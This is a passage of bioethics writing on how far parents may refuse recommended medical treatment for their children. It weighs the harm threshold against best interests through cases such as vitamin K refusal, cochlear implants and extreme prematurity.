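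The trustee model is a good answer to parents who want the final say simply because they enjoy having it. It is a weaker answer to parents with several children, because a trustee for three children has to divide time and money among them and will often have to give one child less than the best. The parents' own needs are harder to fit into the model, but a parent who is never allowed to rest is unlikely to remain a good trustee for long.

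Birchley accepts that the interests of parents and child must be balanced, but he denies that a harm threshold strikes the right balance in every case. Sometimes the child could gain substantially with little burden on the parents, and the threshold still allows the parents to refuse as long as the child's loss falls short of serious harm. He also notes that the combined interests of a family's members will often outweigh one child's. Without a floor like Ross's, balancing interests could therefore justify choices well beyond the harm threshold.

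Diekema's claim that families need freedom from intrusion is another argument from family interests. Auckland and Goold describe overruling parents as an intrusion into private decisions. Archard and colleagues answer that "private" can mean either out of public view or exempt from public regulation, and that the first does not imply the second. Domestic violence, for example, usually happens out of public view, and the state rightly punishes it. Archard and colleagues are right about the word "private", but Diekema's claim that families do worse when outsiders keep interfering doesn't depend on it. His claim is plausible for repeated supervision, but much less so for a single treatment decision.

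### Disagreement about values

Parents and doctors can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about treatment because they weigh the same outcomes differently. Wilkinson gives the example of a child who would survive in a state of minimal consciousness. Even a perfect prognosis would not settle how to weigh the child's continued existence against the discomfort of treatment. Wilkinson and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argue that when such a disagreement is reasonable, others should defer to the parents' values "just because there is reasonable disagreement", not because the parents are right.

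Archard and colleagues object that if the doctors' view is reasonable too, the disagreement is no more a reason to follow the parents than to follow the doctors. They add that some disputes concern the diagnosis or what a treatment will achieve, and they see no reason why medical expertise should not decide those.

Auckland and Goold value parental authority partly because it lets parents pass on their views and religious commitments to their children, which could break the symmetry. Archard and colleagues reply that choosing a treatment is different from bringing up a child in a faith, and that liberal philosophers disagree about whether parents may pass on their values at all.

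The symmetry objection succeeds against an argument that relies on disagreement alone, because pluralism explains only why the doctors' values should not win automatically. The objection is weaker once one considers who has to live with the decision, since parents may care for the child for decades while the doctors will care for many other patients. The case for favoring the parents' values therefore has to rest on the parents' interests as well as on pluralism.

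Pluralism also sets a different limit on parental discretion than the harm threshold does, because it protects choices that are open to reasonable dispute, however much is at stake. It applies to the refusal of a cochlear implant, which Bradfield discusses, because the parents may value a life in the Deaf community that the doctors see mainly as a loss. It may also apply to parents who want ventilation to continue for a child with severe brain damage. It does not protect a refusal that no reasonable set of values supports, even when little is at stake.

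Wilkinson tries to bring the two boundaries together by saying that reasonable disagreement is more likely when the benefits or harms of treatment are small. This is doubtful when the benefit is small but certain. He lists immunization against a common childhood illness among the morally uncertain cases, yet he also writes that it is in a child's interests to be immunized. If it is, a parent's refusal has to be defended on some ground other than uncertainty about the child's interests.

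### Suboptimal choices outside the hospital

Parents make second-best choices every day, and hardly anyone thinks the state should stop them. Wilkinson gives the examples of diet, schooling and screen time. Diekema observes that the law does not make parents pay for college, although most children would benefit from it. He also admits to exposing his children to a small risk for his own convenience when he takes them in the car to fetch a coffee and a video. If parents may make these choices, consistency seems to require that they may also choose a slightly worse treatment.

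Wilkinson and Nair distinguish what should happen from what the law should permit. Parents who feed a child badly may be doing wrong even though the state leaves them alone, because inspecting family meals would be intrusive and expensive. If society accepts these choices only for that reason, the examples prove little about hospitals, where parents have already brought the child to professionals and everyone involved can see the choice.

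Few people would say that Diekema wrongs his children by taking them along on the trip for coffee, so his convenience must carry at least a little moral weight against their safety. This supports the second claim behind the zone, that parents have no moral duty to maximize their child's well-being. But that support rests on the parents' own interests, so it does not extend to a worse choice that benefits nobody.

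### Whether medicine is like music lessons

Wilkinson and Nair extend the comparison to whether a child should learn a language, a musical instrument or a sport. People leave those decisions to parents, and Wilkinson and Nair would treat medical decisions consistently with them. Birchley's 2016 article rejects the comparison, in four steps:

1. Parents' authority comes with a duty to benefit the child. Birchley traces this idea to John Locke and finds it in Ross too, since her theory requires parents to provide what a child needs to become an autonomous adult.
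2. Some goods matter more than others because people need them whatever else they want. The philosopher John Rawls called these primary goods. Birchley puts the benefits of medicine in this group and places French lessons and lacrosse among the goods that people pursue according to taste.
3. People know far more about which treatments work than about which hobbies improve a life, and most people in liberal societies accept that medical benefits are real benefits.
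4. Parents therefore have a duty to agree to treatment that benefits their child.

Birchley accepts that competent adults may refuse a flu vaccine, painkillers or malaria tablets, because they have decided that the risk is worth taking. But when parents refuse these for their child, the child bears a risk that the parents chose.

Diekema also relied on primary goods. In his 2015 article, Birchley explains that Diekema linked harm to a child's basic needs, an idea that comes from Rawls's list. Diekema uses the list to decide how badly off a child must be before the state steps in, whereas Birchley uses it to decide what parents must provide. They can both be right that health is a primary good and still disagree about whether parents owe their child enough of it or every improvement medicine can offer.

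This is the weakest part of Birchley's argument. Health is a primary good because a person needs it for almost everything else, but that is a much better reason to insist on treatment that keeps a child able to grow, learn and play than on treatment that ends a cold one day sooner. The argument also applies outside medicine, because food, sleep, exercise and car journeys all affect health. If parents had a duty to secure every gain in health, Diekema should have stayed at home, and parents might have to make their children play lacrosse. Choices about drugs and choices about diet should both be judged by how much health is at stake.

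### Treatments with small benefits

Birchley's argument leads to different conclusions about three choices in which little seems to be at stake. The first is a complementary medicine that has negligible risks but no scientific evidence behind it. Wilkinson says that parents commonly give children such remedies and that health professionals do not oppose them. Birchley's argument gives no reason to object either, as long as the child also receives any treatment that works, because the child then loses no medical benefit.

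The case of the painful physiotherapy is less clear. Stretching would help the child physically but cause distress, and freedom from distress is also part of the child's well-being. A duty to secure medical benefits does not determine whether the improvement is worth the pain. The parents' knowledge of the child matters here, and their refusal may even be the best choice.

Birchley's argument is most convincing for Jasmine's heel-prick test. If she has one of the rare disorders, early treatment could protect the kind of health she needs for everything else. The test puts almost no burden on her and her family, and it is hard to name a reasonable set of values on which it would be better to leave a treatable disorder undetected. The argument therefore implies that her parents have a duty to accept the test, even though the expected benefit is small.

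Birchley would not always go further and let the hospital force the test on the parents. He agrees with Wilkinson's decision not to seek a court order against parents who refused a vitamin K injection for their newborn, but for a different reason. He thinks doctors should respect such refusals mainly to keep the parents engaged, so that they can help the child when a more pressing danger arises. He doubts that being overruled would have done those parents much harm. He has known parents who refused basic preventive care and were devastated when their children suffered catastrophic consequences, so overruling parents can sometimes protect their interests as well as the child's.

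### How much room these arguments leave

The arguments from parents' knowledge and from pluralism justify only a narrow zone of discretion. Parents' knowledge of their child is a reason to accept choices that doctors think are worse but that may turn out to be best, such as refusing the stretches. Pluralism is a reason to accept choices that are worse by the doctors' values but not by every reasonable set of values. Explaining why the parents should decide in those cases also requires appealing to the parents' own interests.

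The case for a wide zone, one that extends to the threshold of harm and includes choices everyone agrees are worse for the child, rests mainly on the interests of parents and siblings. Those interests most clearly justify a choice that spares someone in the family a real burden. Jasmine's parents gain almost nothing by refusing the test, so protecting their choice requires the further claim that parents should not have to justify each departure from the best option. This claim is reasonable for the many small decisions of family life, since a family that had to defend all of them would have little freedom left. It is less convincing for a single decision in a hospital, where staff can ask the parents for their reasons.

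If that addition fails, deference to Jasmine's parents is only a policy, justified by the trust it preserves and the conflict it avoids. In the first row of the earlier table of invented numbers, refusing a slightly better therapy left the child at 70, close enough to the best result to stay in the zone. Suppose that imposing the therapy would leave the child at 75 instead, and that the parents would resent being overruled but would keep bringing the child to appointments. The zone would still protect their refusal, but a policy aimed only at this child's welfare would favour overriding them.

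## What counts as harming a child

The zone of parental discretion ends where the parents' choice would probably do the child significant harm, so the staff at a consultation need a definition of harm. Diekema and many others draw on Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests. Feinberg also required the setback to be wrongful, meaning that it violates the person's rights.

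### Set-backs to interests

Feinberg separated welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests include health, a normally functioning body, freedom from absorbing pain, emotional stability and the capacity for friendship. Ulterior interests are a person's larger aims, such as writing good novels or raising a family. Few people make much progress toward these aims if their welfare interests are unmet. A newborn has no larger aims yet, so a doctor judging whether a choice would harm a baby mainly considers welfare interests. Welfare interests overlap heavily with the basic needs Diekema used to identify harm.

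The word "wrongful" rules out some set-backs. Archard and colleagues give the example of a person who stops a crime. The would-be criminal loses something he wanted, but he had no right to it, so on Feinberg's account the person who stopped him did not harm him.

This requirement causes trouble when staff decide whether to override parents. If Holly's parents refuse her feeding tube and she stays badly undernourished, her health suffers whatever anyone thinks of her parents. To call the set-back wrongful, the staff must also decide that her parents owed her the tube, which is much of what is in dispute. Saunders argues that this use of the word is circular. People say that parents who don't feed a child properly are harming the child, but they don't say this of strangers who aren't feeding the child either, because they already think that feeding the child is the parents' job. If "harmful"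 only means "bad enough to justify intervention", harm cannot also be the reason intervention is justified.

The five questions avoid circularity if "harm" in them means only a setback. The staff can first estimate how much the parents' choice would set the child back, and then decide whether that justifies overriding the parents.

Judging whether a child is being harmed still requires knowing what the child's interests are. Archard and colleagues point out that the harm and best interests tests both depend on the concept of interests, because significant harm is a setback to interests beyond some level of seriousness and best interests is the optimal promotion of interests. To decide Holly's case by harm, the staff must weigh her health against her pleasure in eating and her place at home, and a judge deciding what was best for her would weigh the same things. McDougall accepted this in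 *Indeterminacy and the normative basis of the harm threshold*, where she called for a comprehensive account of children's interests that supporters of either test could use.

Under the harm test, the staff don't have to rank all the options. Wilkinson imagines a child who is still hungry after supper. A second helping might be in the child's best interests, but it would be odd to say that going without one harms the child. The staff still need to know roughly how bad a choice would be for the child, and for that they need something to compare it with.

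### Choosing a baseline

Whether going without the tube significantly harms Holly can depend on whether we compare it with her life now or with her life if she had the tube. Suppose, with invented numbers on the same scale as before, that her life rates 40 now and would stay at 40 without the tube. With the tube, and enough help for her parents to keep her at home, it would rate 80. A loss of 30 or more counts as significant harm.

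| What the staff compare the refusal with | Rating | Loss from the refusal | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly as she is now | 40 | 0 | No, only a missed benefit |
| Holly with the tube | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| Holly as well off as her parents owe it to her to be | 60 if they owe her an adequate life, 80 if they owe her the best | 20 or 40 | It depends on what they owe her |

Wilkinson separates harming a child from failing to benefit one using a neutral reference point. A harm leaves the child worse off than that point, while a failure to benefit leaves the child no better off. Many people also think harming is worse. If Holly's present condition is the neutral point, her parents are only denying her a benefit, however large, and their refusal stays within the zone of parental discretion.

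A child's present condition is a poor baseline for judging harm, though, because children are supposed to develop. A boy who cannot talk at one and still cannot talk at six is no worse off than he was at one, yet something has gone badly wrong for him. On this baseline, parents could also refuse almost any treatment for a stable condition without harming the child, since the child's condition would not get worse.

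Measuring harm against what parents owe their child has a different problem. It brings back the question of the parents' duties, which the staff had set aside along with wrongfulness, and two people who agree on every fact about Holly can still reach different answers.

The remaining option is to compare the parents' choice with the recommended treatment, as the earlier formula for the harm of their decision does. This gives the most sensible answer for Holly, but it removes the difference in kind between a harm and a missed benefit. Every suboptimal choice then involves some loss, and the zone includes suboptimal choices only because small losses don't count as significant.

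Even a large loss may not justify intervention. Saunders describes parents who move house for work. Their child has to change schools and leave friends behind, and is worse off than before the move and than if the family had stayed. The loss may be significant, but nobody should stop the move if the child still has a good life overall. Saunders would therefore replace the harm threshold with a standard of "good enough" parenting, under which others may interfere only when parents' decisions are bad, not merely suboptimal. He leaves open whether "good enough" means the same level for every child or depends on the best available to that child.

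Both versions cause problems in a hospital. If the level is the same for everyone, the parents of a dying child may have no acceptable choice, because no treatment can bring the child up to it. If the level depends on the best available option, the child who moved house may fall below it. It seems better to consider both how much the child loses from the refusal and how badly off the child ends up. Holly loses 40 points and ends up at 40, which is bad on both counts. A child who would rate 95 with treatment and 60 without it loses nearly as much but still lives fairly well, so overriding that child's parents is harder to defend.

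### Whether harm is clearer than best interests

People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how big the loss is. Birchley argued in 2015 that harm is therefore as indeterminate as best interests, so people can apply the test to the same facts and reach opposite answers without misusing it. He took his evidence from English child protection law, where a court can take a child into care only if the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. The Children Act 1989 defines harm as "ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development", but English courts have disagreed about whether a child's cultural background affects how serious a harm is.

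Birchley also compared four cases involving childless couples of African origin living in Britain. Each couple had gone to a clinic in Africa for unconventional fertility treatment and had come back with a baby. DNA tests ruled out each woman as the mother, though each was convinced that the child was hers. All four couples apparently gave the babies exemplary care. One judge found a risk of harm because the child would grow up believing in a miraculous birth, might be devastated to learn the truth, and would have no family medical history. The court removed that child permanently. In two of the other cases, the couples kept the baby, according to press reports.

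These cases are weaker evidence than they look. In one of the two where the couple kept the baby, the judge found that the child had suffered harm but that the couple had not inflicted it. That distinction matters in care proceedings because the statute requires the harm to result from inadequate parental care. It matters little in a consultation, where staff are judging the effects of a decision that the parents have undoubtedly made. Birchley also did not show how judges would have decided the same four cases on best interests alone, so the comparison cannot show which test gives less consistent results.

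His medical example, withdrawing life support from a very sick child, is better. Doing so may be a catastrophic harm or no harm at all, depending on how one values the life the child would otherwise have. Gillam found harm easier to judge than best interests in the case of the ventilated child, but she was considering whether continued ventilation would hurt the child. If the parents had wanted to stop ventilation and the doctors had wanted to continue, harm would have been as hard to judge as best interests.

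McDougall, Wilkinson and Nair, and the barrister Charles Foster all replied to Birchley and accepted that harm is indeterminate. McDougall's moral arguments for the threshold don't depend on harm being precise. Wilkinson later made a similar point, arguing that harm is no vaguer than best interests, so the objection removes only one possible argument for the harm threshold. Foster defended the threshold where English law already uses it. He called harm "useful for triage" and thought people can sometimes see harm more easily than best interests in ethically complex cases.

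In his 2016 response, Birchley made concessions too, accepting that the two tests would give different answers if everyone used the same ranked list of harms and interests, and that thinking about harm can help people work out what a child's interests are. But nobody has such a list. To be sure of deciding a case identically, two rational people would have to agree on the options, the possible outcomes, and each outcome's probability and value. Competent adults disagree about whether dying, being in pain or living with a disability is a harm, so the answer under either test depends on the values of the person using it.

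This shared conclusion is a bigger problem for the zone than for the harm threshold as a legal rule. McDougall and Wilkinson can defend the threshold without claiming it is easy to apply, but Gillam recommended harm partly because her consultation group found it easier to judge. If the zone's edge depends on its users' values, another hospital's group may draw it elsewhere. Archard and colleagues would not count ease in the zone's favour anyway, because they think a decision about a child's life should not be simple.

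Saunders argues that harm must be at least as clear as best interests. Judging best interests means considering harms and benefits, so it involves any uncertainty about harm as well as any uncertainty about benefits. The argument works only if people can judge harm without considering benefits. The staff cannot do that for Baby P, whose heart surgery would hurt him but might let him grow up, because the harm of refusing the surgery is the loss of that benefit.

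Archard and colleagues conclude instead that "best" sets a clearer standard than "significant". Nobody can promote a child's interests beyond what is best, so "best" marks an endpoint, whereas "significant" needs a cut-off somewhere short of that, and it is unclear where the cut-off should be.

In practice, the best-interests test is hard to apply in some cases and the harm test in others. Suppose one treatment would leave a child between 70 and 80 points and another would leave the child between 72 and 82. Nobody can say which is better, but choosing the wrong one would leave the child at most 12 points worse off, far below the threshold of 30, so the parents may choose either. Now suppose treatment would leave a child at 80 and refusal would leave the child between 40 and 60. Treatment is obviously better, but refusal would leave the child 20 to 40 points worse off, and nobody can say whether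 that reaches the threshold.

Gillam's ventilated child resembles the case of the two similar treatments, because a child who is probably unaware of anything has little to gain or lose either way. Harm is the more useful test in such cases. Archard and colleagues are right about refusals like the one in the other example, where everyone knows what would be best but is unsure how bad the alternative is.

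A threshold for harm settles many cases even though nobody can say exactly where it lies. Wilkinson considers the refusal of a blood transfusion for an injured child a clear case, because there is no reasonable disagreement about whether the child should have it. Birchley answers that nobody needs a test for clear cases, since everyone already agrees, for example, that parents must not hit a child on the head with a saucepan. In the complex cases where people want guidance, he thinks "harm" merely names judgments they have reached on other grounds.

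He overlooks the clearly mild cases, such as the refusal of Jasmine's heel-prick test, where the two tests lead to different decisions. Unclear cases need a default. If staff must establish significant harm before they override a refusal, the refusal stands when it is unclear whether the harm is significant.

Birchley also worries that harm may not cover everything that matters to a decision, and that if it is the only ground for challenging parents, people will start describing their other concerns as harms. The zone would then shrink without anyone having argued that it should.

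### Refusing a cochlear implant

When parents refuse a cochlear implant for a deaf child, people disagree about whether deafness is a loss at all, not just about how much harm parents may allow. Bradfield discusses children who became deaf before they learned to speak and are too young to have a view of their own.

The studies he cites make a strong medical case for the implant. Ten years after the operation, implanted children hear and speak about as well as hearing children do, and by high school 75% of them are in mainstream education. People with profound hearing loss also have higher rates of mental illness, isolation, unemployment and imprisonment.

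Savulescu concludes that failing to give a profoundly deaf child a cochlear implant amounts to neglect. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word to mark a culture, reply that they belong to a linguistic minority and that their disadvantages come from a society designed for hearing people. Some of them compare giving a child an implant to trying to change the colour of the child's skin.

A disadvantage caused by society still affects the child. A deaf man who cannot find work because employers won't adapt is still out of work, and his parents could not have counted on employers changing before he grew up. The comparison with skin colour is harder to answer. A child who faces racism is also worse off than he might be, yet hardly anyone would say that his parents harm him by not changing his skin colour. If that is right, a large disadvantage is not enough to make the refusal a harm. One must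 also think that deafness is bad for the child in itself, or that parents owe their child hearing but not a different skin colour.

Savulescu thinks deafness is bad in itself. He says that deaf people miss music and human voices, and that no social reform would let them hear an approaching tiger roar. Bradfield answers that only people who have experienced sound can value it, that deaf people may develop sharper vision, and that doorbells and alarms can flash. Flashing alarms are a fair reply to the point about danger, but they don't address the loss of music. Bradfield's claim about experience also rules out too much, since by the same reasoning a hearing person couldn't value growing up in Deaf culture.

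Whether refusing a cochlear implant harms a child also depends on the baseline. Refusal takes nothing away from the child as they are now, but compared with a child who has the implant, they lose spoken language and a wider choice of friends, partners and jobs. Some opponents of implants would wait until the child is old enough to decide. Waiting looks neutral if the baseline is the child's present state, but it uses up the years in which an implant works best. Bradfield points out that a child with an implant can learn to sign too.

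Staff may not have to decide whether deafness is bad in itself, because both sides want the child to have a language. A child whose Deaf parents sign at home will acquire a language and a place in a community without an implant. But about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents. If those parents refuse the implant and never learn to sign, the child could reach school age without being fluent in any language, an outcome neither side defends. The Deaf parents' refusal can therefore fall within the zone, while refusal of the same operation by hearing parents who don't learn to sign falls outside it.

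Bradfield also sees a difference between these families, but in the bond between parent and child. He thinks an implant may strengthen that bond in a hearing family and strain it in a Deaf one. He still reaches the same conclusion for both, largely because a forced implant could do damage. That is a reason against overriding the parents, and it doesn't settle whether their refusal harms the child.

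### Telling parents that they are harming their child

Birchley also objects to the word "harm". He thinks it condemns parents in a way that "against the child's best interests" does not, and that doctors who use it may seem confrontational and alienate the parents. As evidence, he notes that English judges in contemporary cases do not describe a religious refusal of life-saving blood products as harm. He admits other explanations, including that the statute requires a finding of harm only in certain kinds of proceedings. He adds that family judges often address parents in general, so their choice of words is also a message to the public.

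Archard and colleagues report a similar objection from the barristers Katie Gollop and Sarah Pope, who argue that a harm threshold would force doctors to call parents' choices harmful to get a case before a judge. A parent who believes suffering is a test with a spiritual reward might choose a treatment that causes significant harm and still be wholly committed to the child's good.

Gollop and Pope draw on the case of a mother who disagreed with health professionals about antibiotics for her severely disabled daughter. The local authority treated each time she had not accepted medical advice as evidence of significant harm. The girl went into residential care, and for six months her mother had only limited access to her. Wilkinson replies that the threshold need not work this way. In care proceedings, the court considers whether the parents are a danger to the child. If it considered only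 whether a particular treatment, or refusing it, was dangerous, it would have no reason to take the child away.

Wilkinson calls it an open empirical question whether parents find "significantly harmful" harder to accept from a court than "not in their best interests". Gollop and Pope suspect that no wording helps when someone takes a child from a parent. Saunders complains that Birchley gives little evidence, and he expects parents to resent any interference and perhaps to prefer the test that permits less of it. He still sees practical reasons to avoid the word "harm". But his own standard would hardly be kinder to parents, since it judges the parenting of those who lose to be "substandard".

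Staff can avoid most of this difficulty by using the five questions, which guide their decision but do not dictate what they say to the family. Holly's doctor can tell her parents that without the tube she will keep choking at meals and stay badly undernourished, and need not say that they are harming her. The word "harm" sounds accusing largely because it implies a wrong, which Feinberg included in his definition. Staff can leave that idea out when they judge how the refusal affects Holly. The hospital would find the word harder to avoid if it went to court over the tube in a place where the law requires proof of harm.

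## How likely and how serious the harm must be

When Gillam and her colleagues discussed the 24-week baby, she asked whether anyone could be "sure enough" that the parents' decision was "bad enough" to justify overriding it. The two answers can differ. Doctors are sure that a newborn is better off with a vitamin K injection, but refusing it rarely causes harm. When parents refuse intensive care for an extremely premature baby, a great deal is at stake, but nobody knows whether treatment would give that baby a good life or only some painful weeks before death.

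Supporters of a harm threshold rarely say how likely or how serious the harm must be. Wilkinson deliberately left the level open in 2019, and the usual formulas differ. Gillam requires a significant set-back that is predictable "with a reasonable degree of probability", whereas Diekema requires a significant risk of serious harm. A one-in-ten chance of death is a significant risk, but few people would call death probable at those odds. Taylor already finds Diekema's threshold extremely high, given parents' duty to safeguard their children, and a rule that requires probable harm sets an even higher one.

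### Combining probability with severity

Jasmine, the newborn whose parents declined the heel-prick test, developed a fever later that night. A junior doctor wanted to admit her for antibiotics, but her parents refused and planned to take her home. Wilkinson and Nair put her risk of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening infection, at up to 10%, and they think a court order would have been justified.

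Suppose others may override parents only if serious harm is more likely than not. Under this probable-harm rule, Jasmine's parents may take her home, because she probably isn't infected. The alternative is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its chance of happening:

expected loss = chance of the harm × size of the loss if it happens

The table applies both rules to four refusals. The chances for vitamin K and antibiotics are Wilkinson and Nair's, and the other numbers are invented. Losses are on the same 100-point scale as before. The probable-harm rule requires a chance above 50% of losing at least 30 points, and the expected-loss rule requires an expected loss of at least 5 points.

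| What the parents refuse | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Probable-harm rule | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K injection | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.008 | Accept | Accept |
| Antibiotics for Jasmine's fever | 10% | 80 | 8 | Accept | Override |
| A slightly better therapy | 90% | 10 | 9 | Accept | Override |
| A life-saving transfusion | 90% | 80 | 72 | Override | Override |

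The probable-harm rule gives the wrong answer about the antibiotics, and the expected-loss rule does so about the therapy because it treats an almost certain minor loss like a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Applied strictly, the expected-loss rule would remove many of the small choices that the zone of parental discretion is meant to protect.

Staff can avoid both mistakes by first checking whether the possible harm is serious, and then accepting a lower probability for more serious harms. Diekema's wording allows this, but Gillam's does only if a "reasonable degree of probability" can be as low as one in ten when a child might die.

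The threshold of 30 in the earlier examples applied to estimates that already included the chances of good and bad outcomes. Jasmine's expected loss without antibiotics is only 8, so 30 is too high a threshold for expected losses, though it can still mark which possible losses are serious. Any expected-loss threshold above 0.008 and no higher than 8 would give Wilkinson and Nair's answers to both of her parents' refusals. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, so her case does little to narrow down where the threshold belongs.

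How likely the harm must be also depends on how much the treatment would burden a child who turns out not to need it. If doctors treat every baby with Jasmine's 10% risk, nine in ten will get antibiotics and a hospital stay they didn't need. That burden is small compared with the benefit of treating the tenth. But a 10% risk would be a poor reason to impose something as toxic as Colin Newmark's chemotherapy.

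### The vitamin K injection

Doctors give newborns a vitamin K injection to prevent a rare bleeding disorder that can kill. Wilkinson and Nair estimate that the disorder affects about 1 in 10,000 British babies who do not have the injection. Published estimates for the late form range from about 1 to 8 in 10,000, but even at the top of that range the expected loss would be less than a tenth of a point.

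Jasmine's parents refused the vitamin K injection because they thought it was unnatural and had read that it might cause cancer. Her doctor explained that careful research had found no link, but the parents also refused vitamin K by mouth. Wilkinson and Nair would allow both refusals, for the general reasons they give for a harm threshold: uncertainty, the parents' own interests and consistency with other decisions parents make.

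Uncertainty is the weakest of these reasons in Jasmine's case. Wilkinson and Nair say that the injection is clearly in her interests. They describe medical uncertainty about how to give vitamin K, because the injection seems to work better than the oral form but no randomized trial has compared how well they prevent the disorder. That uncertainty would support parents who wanted the oral form, but Jasmine's parents wanted neither. Birchley also denies that rejecting a medical benefit despite the evidence is a reasonable difference in values.

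The parents' interests better support Wilkinson and Nair's case. Jasmine's parents strongly wanted to care for her naturally, and Wilkinson and Nair give such a wish some weight when the benefit to the child is small or unlikely. This also explains why the same parents should lose the dispute over antibiotics. They wanted to avoid medical treatment just as much, but the risk to Jasmine was now up to a thousand times greater.

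Birchley would leave the refusal alone mainly to keep the parents engaged with the doctors. In his view, the minor harm of overruling them could not outweigh the catastrophe they risked for their child, "however remote". That cannot be right as a general rule, because driving a child to fetch a coffee also carries a remote risk of catastrophe, and we don't expect parents to give up every minor convenience that carries such a risk.

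Birchley's practical reason is better, but it depends on how the parents will react. Respecting their refusal doesn't help the child if they will avoid doctors anyway, or if they would complain about a forced injection but still come back when the child was ill. Wilkinson and Nair would accept the refusal in both situations. Jasmine's case gives Birchley only mixed support, since her parents refused the antibiotics even though the doctors had accepted their refusal of vitamin K, but the family was still in the hospital when she developed a fever.

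Enforcing the vitamin K injection would also be drastic. Wilkinson explains that doctors in England would have to stop the parents leaving the hospital or take the child out of their care, and that either step would need an urgent court order based on significant harm. In his experience, hospital lawyers and social workers would almost certainly not seek an order for this.

American law is less settled. *The Legality of Vitamin K Refusal in the United States* calls refusal an ambiguous form of neglect that the authorities are more likely to recognize if the baby becomes ill. It compares refusal to leaving a child unsecured in a car, which usually has legal consequences only after a crash. But it also quotes an Illinois child-welfare rule that describes vitamin K for newborns as medically necessary.

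Staff cannjudge a refusal by its result, because they must decide before anyone knows whether the baby will bleed. Judging by results is also unfair to parents, because about one in 10,000 couples who refuse the injection will have a baby with the disorder, and that couple made the same choice as the others.

*Vitamin K Prophylaxis in Newborns* reports that refusals have grown in recent years. It cites a 2025 survey of 38 countries in which parents' reluctance was the main barrier to the injection in high-income countries, while poorer countries mostly lacked the drug or trained staff. If 1 in 10,000 newborns who miss the injection have a bleed, 100,000 refusals would lead to about ten cases. A health ministry can reasonably spend money to prevent those cases even though no single refusal is serious enough to override. The five questions apply to one child at a time, so they don't settle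 whether a state should make the injection compulsory.

### Routine vaccination

Wilkinson describes immunization against a common childhood illness as having a certain but small benefit, because severe complications of the illness are very unlikely. "Certain" here means that doctors know vaccination improves a child's chances, although most vaccinated children would have escaped the complications anyway. Refusing routine vaccination, like refusing vitamin K, is almost certainly worse for the child, but only slightly worse on average.

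When one parent wanted a child immunized and the other did not, English courts consistently found that immunization was in the child's interests. Wilkinson thinks it highly unlikely that a court would order it against the wishes of two parents who agreed with each other and were not harming the child in some more obvious way. As with Jasmine's heel-prick test, the difference is that parents who agree have made a decision that someone would have to override.

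This answer depends on how common and how dangerous the disease is. During an outbreak of a disease that often kills unvaccinated children, the same refusal to vaccinate could carry a risk closer to Jasmine's risk of sepsis and so fall outside the zone. Vaccination also protects other people, which may be a reason to compel it even when the risk to the child is small, but that reason does not concern harm to the child.

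### How much extra risk the public would accept

Wilkinson and Nair suggested that surveys could help clarify what people count as a significant risk. Nair and colleagues recruited 242 Americans through an online marketplace for paid tasks and analyzed 178 valid responses. Participants imagined treating a premature baby with a lung disease whose parents objected to the standard drug. The baby's risk of death was 30% without treatment and 15% with that drug. The parents wanted a substitute, which raised the risk of death by 4, 9 or 14 percentage points in different versions of the question.

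Most participants would agree to the substitute that added 4 percentage points of risk, and support fell as the added risk rose. An extra risk of 4 in 100 is 400 times the 1 in 10,000 that Jasmine's parents accepted when they refused vitamin K. It is less than half of Jasmine's risk of sepsis, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because not every baby with sepsis dies. Participants also objected more to a substitute that might cause disability than to one that might cause pain, so they considered severity as well as probability.

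Their answers were not entirely consistent. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with letting the parents refuse treatment altogether, which carried a 30% risk of death, averaged 3.8, but their agreement with a substitute that carried a 29% risk averaged only 3.5. Nair and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to let parents refuse a treatment than to give the child a poor one, or that some participants misunderstood the percentages. Nearly a third of participants would let parents refuse the treatment, whereas more than 80% of the 957 American oncologists in a survey that Nair and colleagues cite found it unacceptable to let parents refuse chemotherapy for a child with a moderate or good prognosis. The public's answers support leaving small risks to parents, but they are too inconsistent to set a precise threshold.

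### Extremely premature babies

For an extremely premature baby, the possible loss is serious, but its probability is hard to judge. Doctors have long spoken of a grey zone in which parents may choose between intensive care and palliative care. Guidelines usually defined this zone by gestational age, or how long the pregnancy had lasted. In 2017 there was reasonable international agreement that it ran from 23 weeks to 24 weeks and 6 days.

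Wilkinson criticized this approach in the article with Gillam and colleagues. He argued that parents' say in the decision should not change overnight because the pregnancy has reached another week, especially as doctors' estimates of gestational age can often be off by a week. Prognosis also depends on the baby's weight and sex, whether the baby is a twin, and whether the mother received steroids before birth. He therefore proposed to define the grey zone by prognosis. In his framework, which South Australian guidelines have adopted, a poor outcome means death or survival with profound disability, such as severe cognitive disability or cerebral palsy so severe that the child cannot walk.

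| Chance of a poor outcome with intensive care | What the doctors should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | Usually provide intensive care |
| Between 50% and 90% | Follow the parents' wishes |
| 90% or more | Usually not provide intensive care |

Wilkinson illustrates how the likelihood of harm affects parental discretion with two imaginary babies, Mary and Mark, each born at 24.3 weeks to a mother who had received steroids. Mary weighs about 750 grams and has a 33% chance of a poor outcome. Mark weighs about 550 grams and has a 71% chance. Under a guideline based on weeks of gestation, doctors would treat them alike. Under Wilkinson's framework, doctors should give Mary intensive care even if her parents object, but Mark's parents may choose whether he receives it.

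A little arithmetic shows what values would support these cut-offs. The reconstruction is not Wilkinson's own. Let q be the chance of a poor outcome with intensive care. Compared with palliative care from birth, let G be how much better a good outcome would be for the baby, and B how much worse a poor one would be. On average, intensive care is better for the baby if

(1 − q) × G > q × B

which is the same as

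B/G < (1 − q)/q

When q is 50%, the right-hand side is 1, so intensive care is better only if a poor outcome would be less bad than a good one would be good. When q is 90%, the right-hand side is one-ninth, so a poor outcome would have to be less than a ninth as bad as a good one would be good. The right-hand side is about 2 for Mary and about 0.4 for Mark.

On this reading, parents may decide when a baby's prognosis is such that the right choice depends on values that reasonable people dispute. To defend refusing intensive care for Mary, her parents would have to think a poor outcome is more than twice as bad as a good outcome is good. That view is extreme because a good outcome may be a whole life. Mark's parents could defend accepting or refusing intensive care without holding extreme views.

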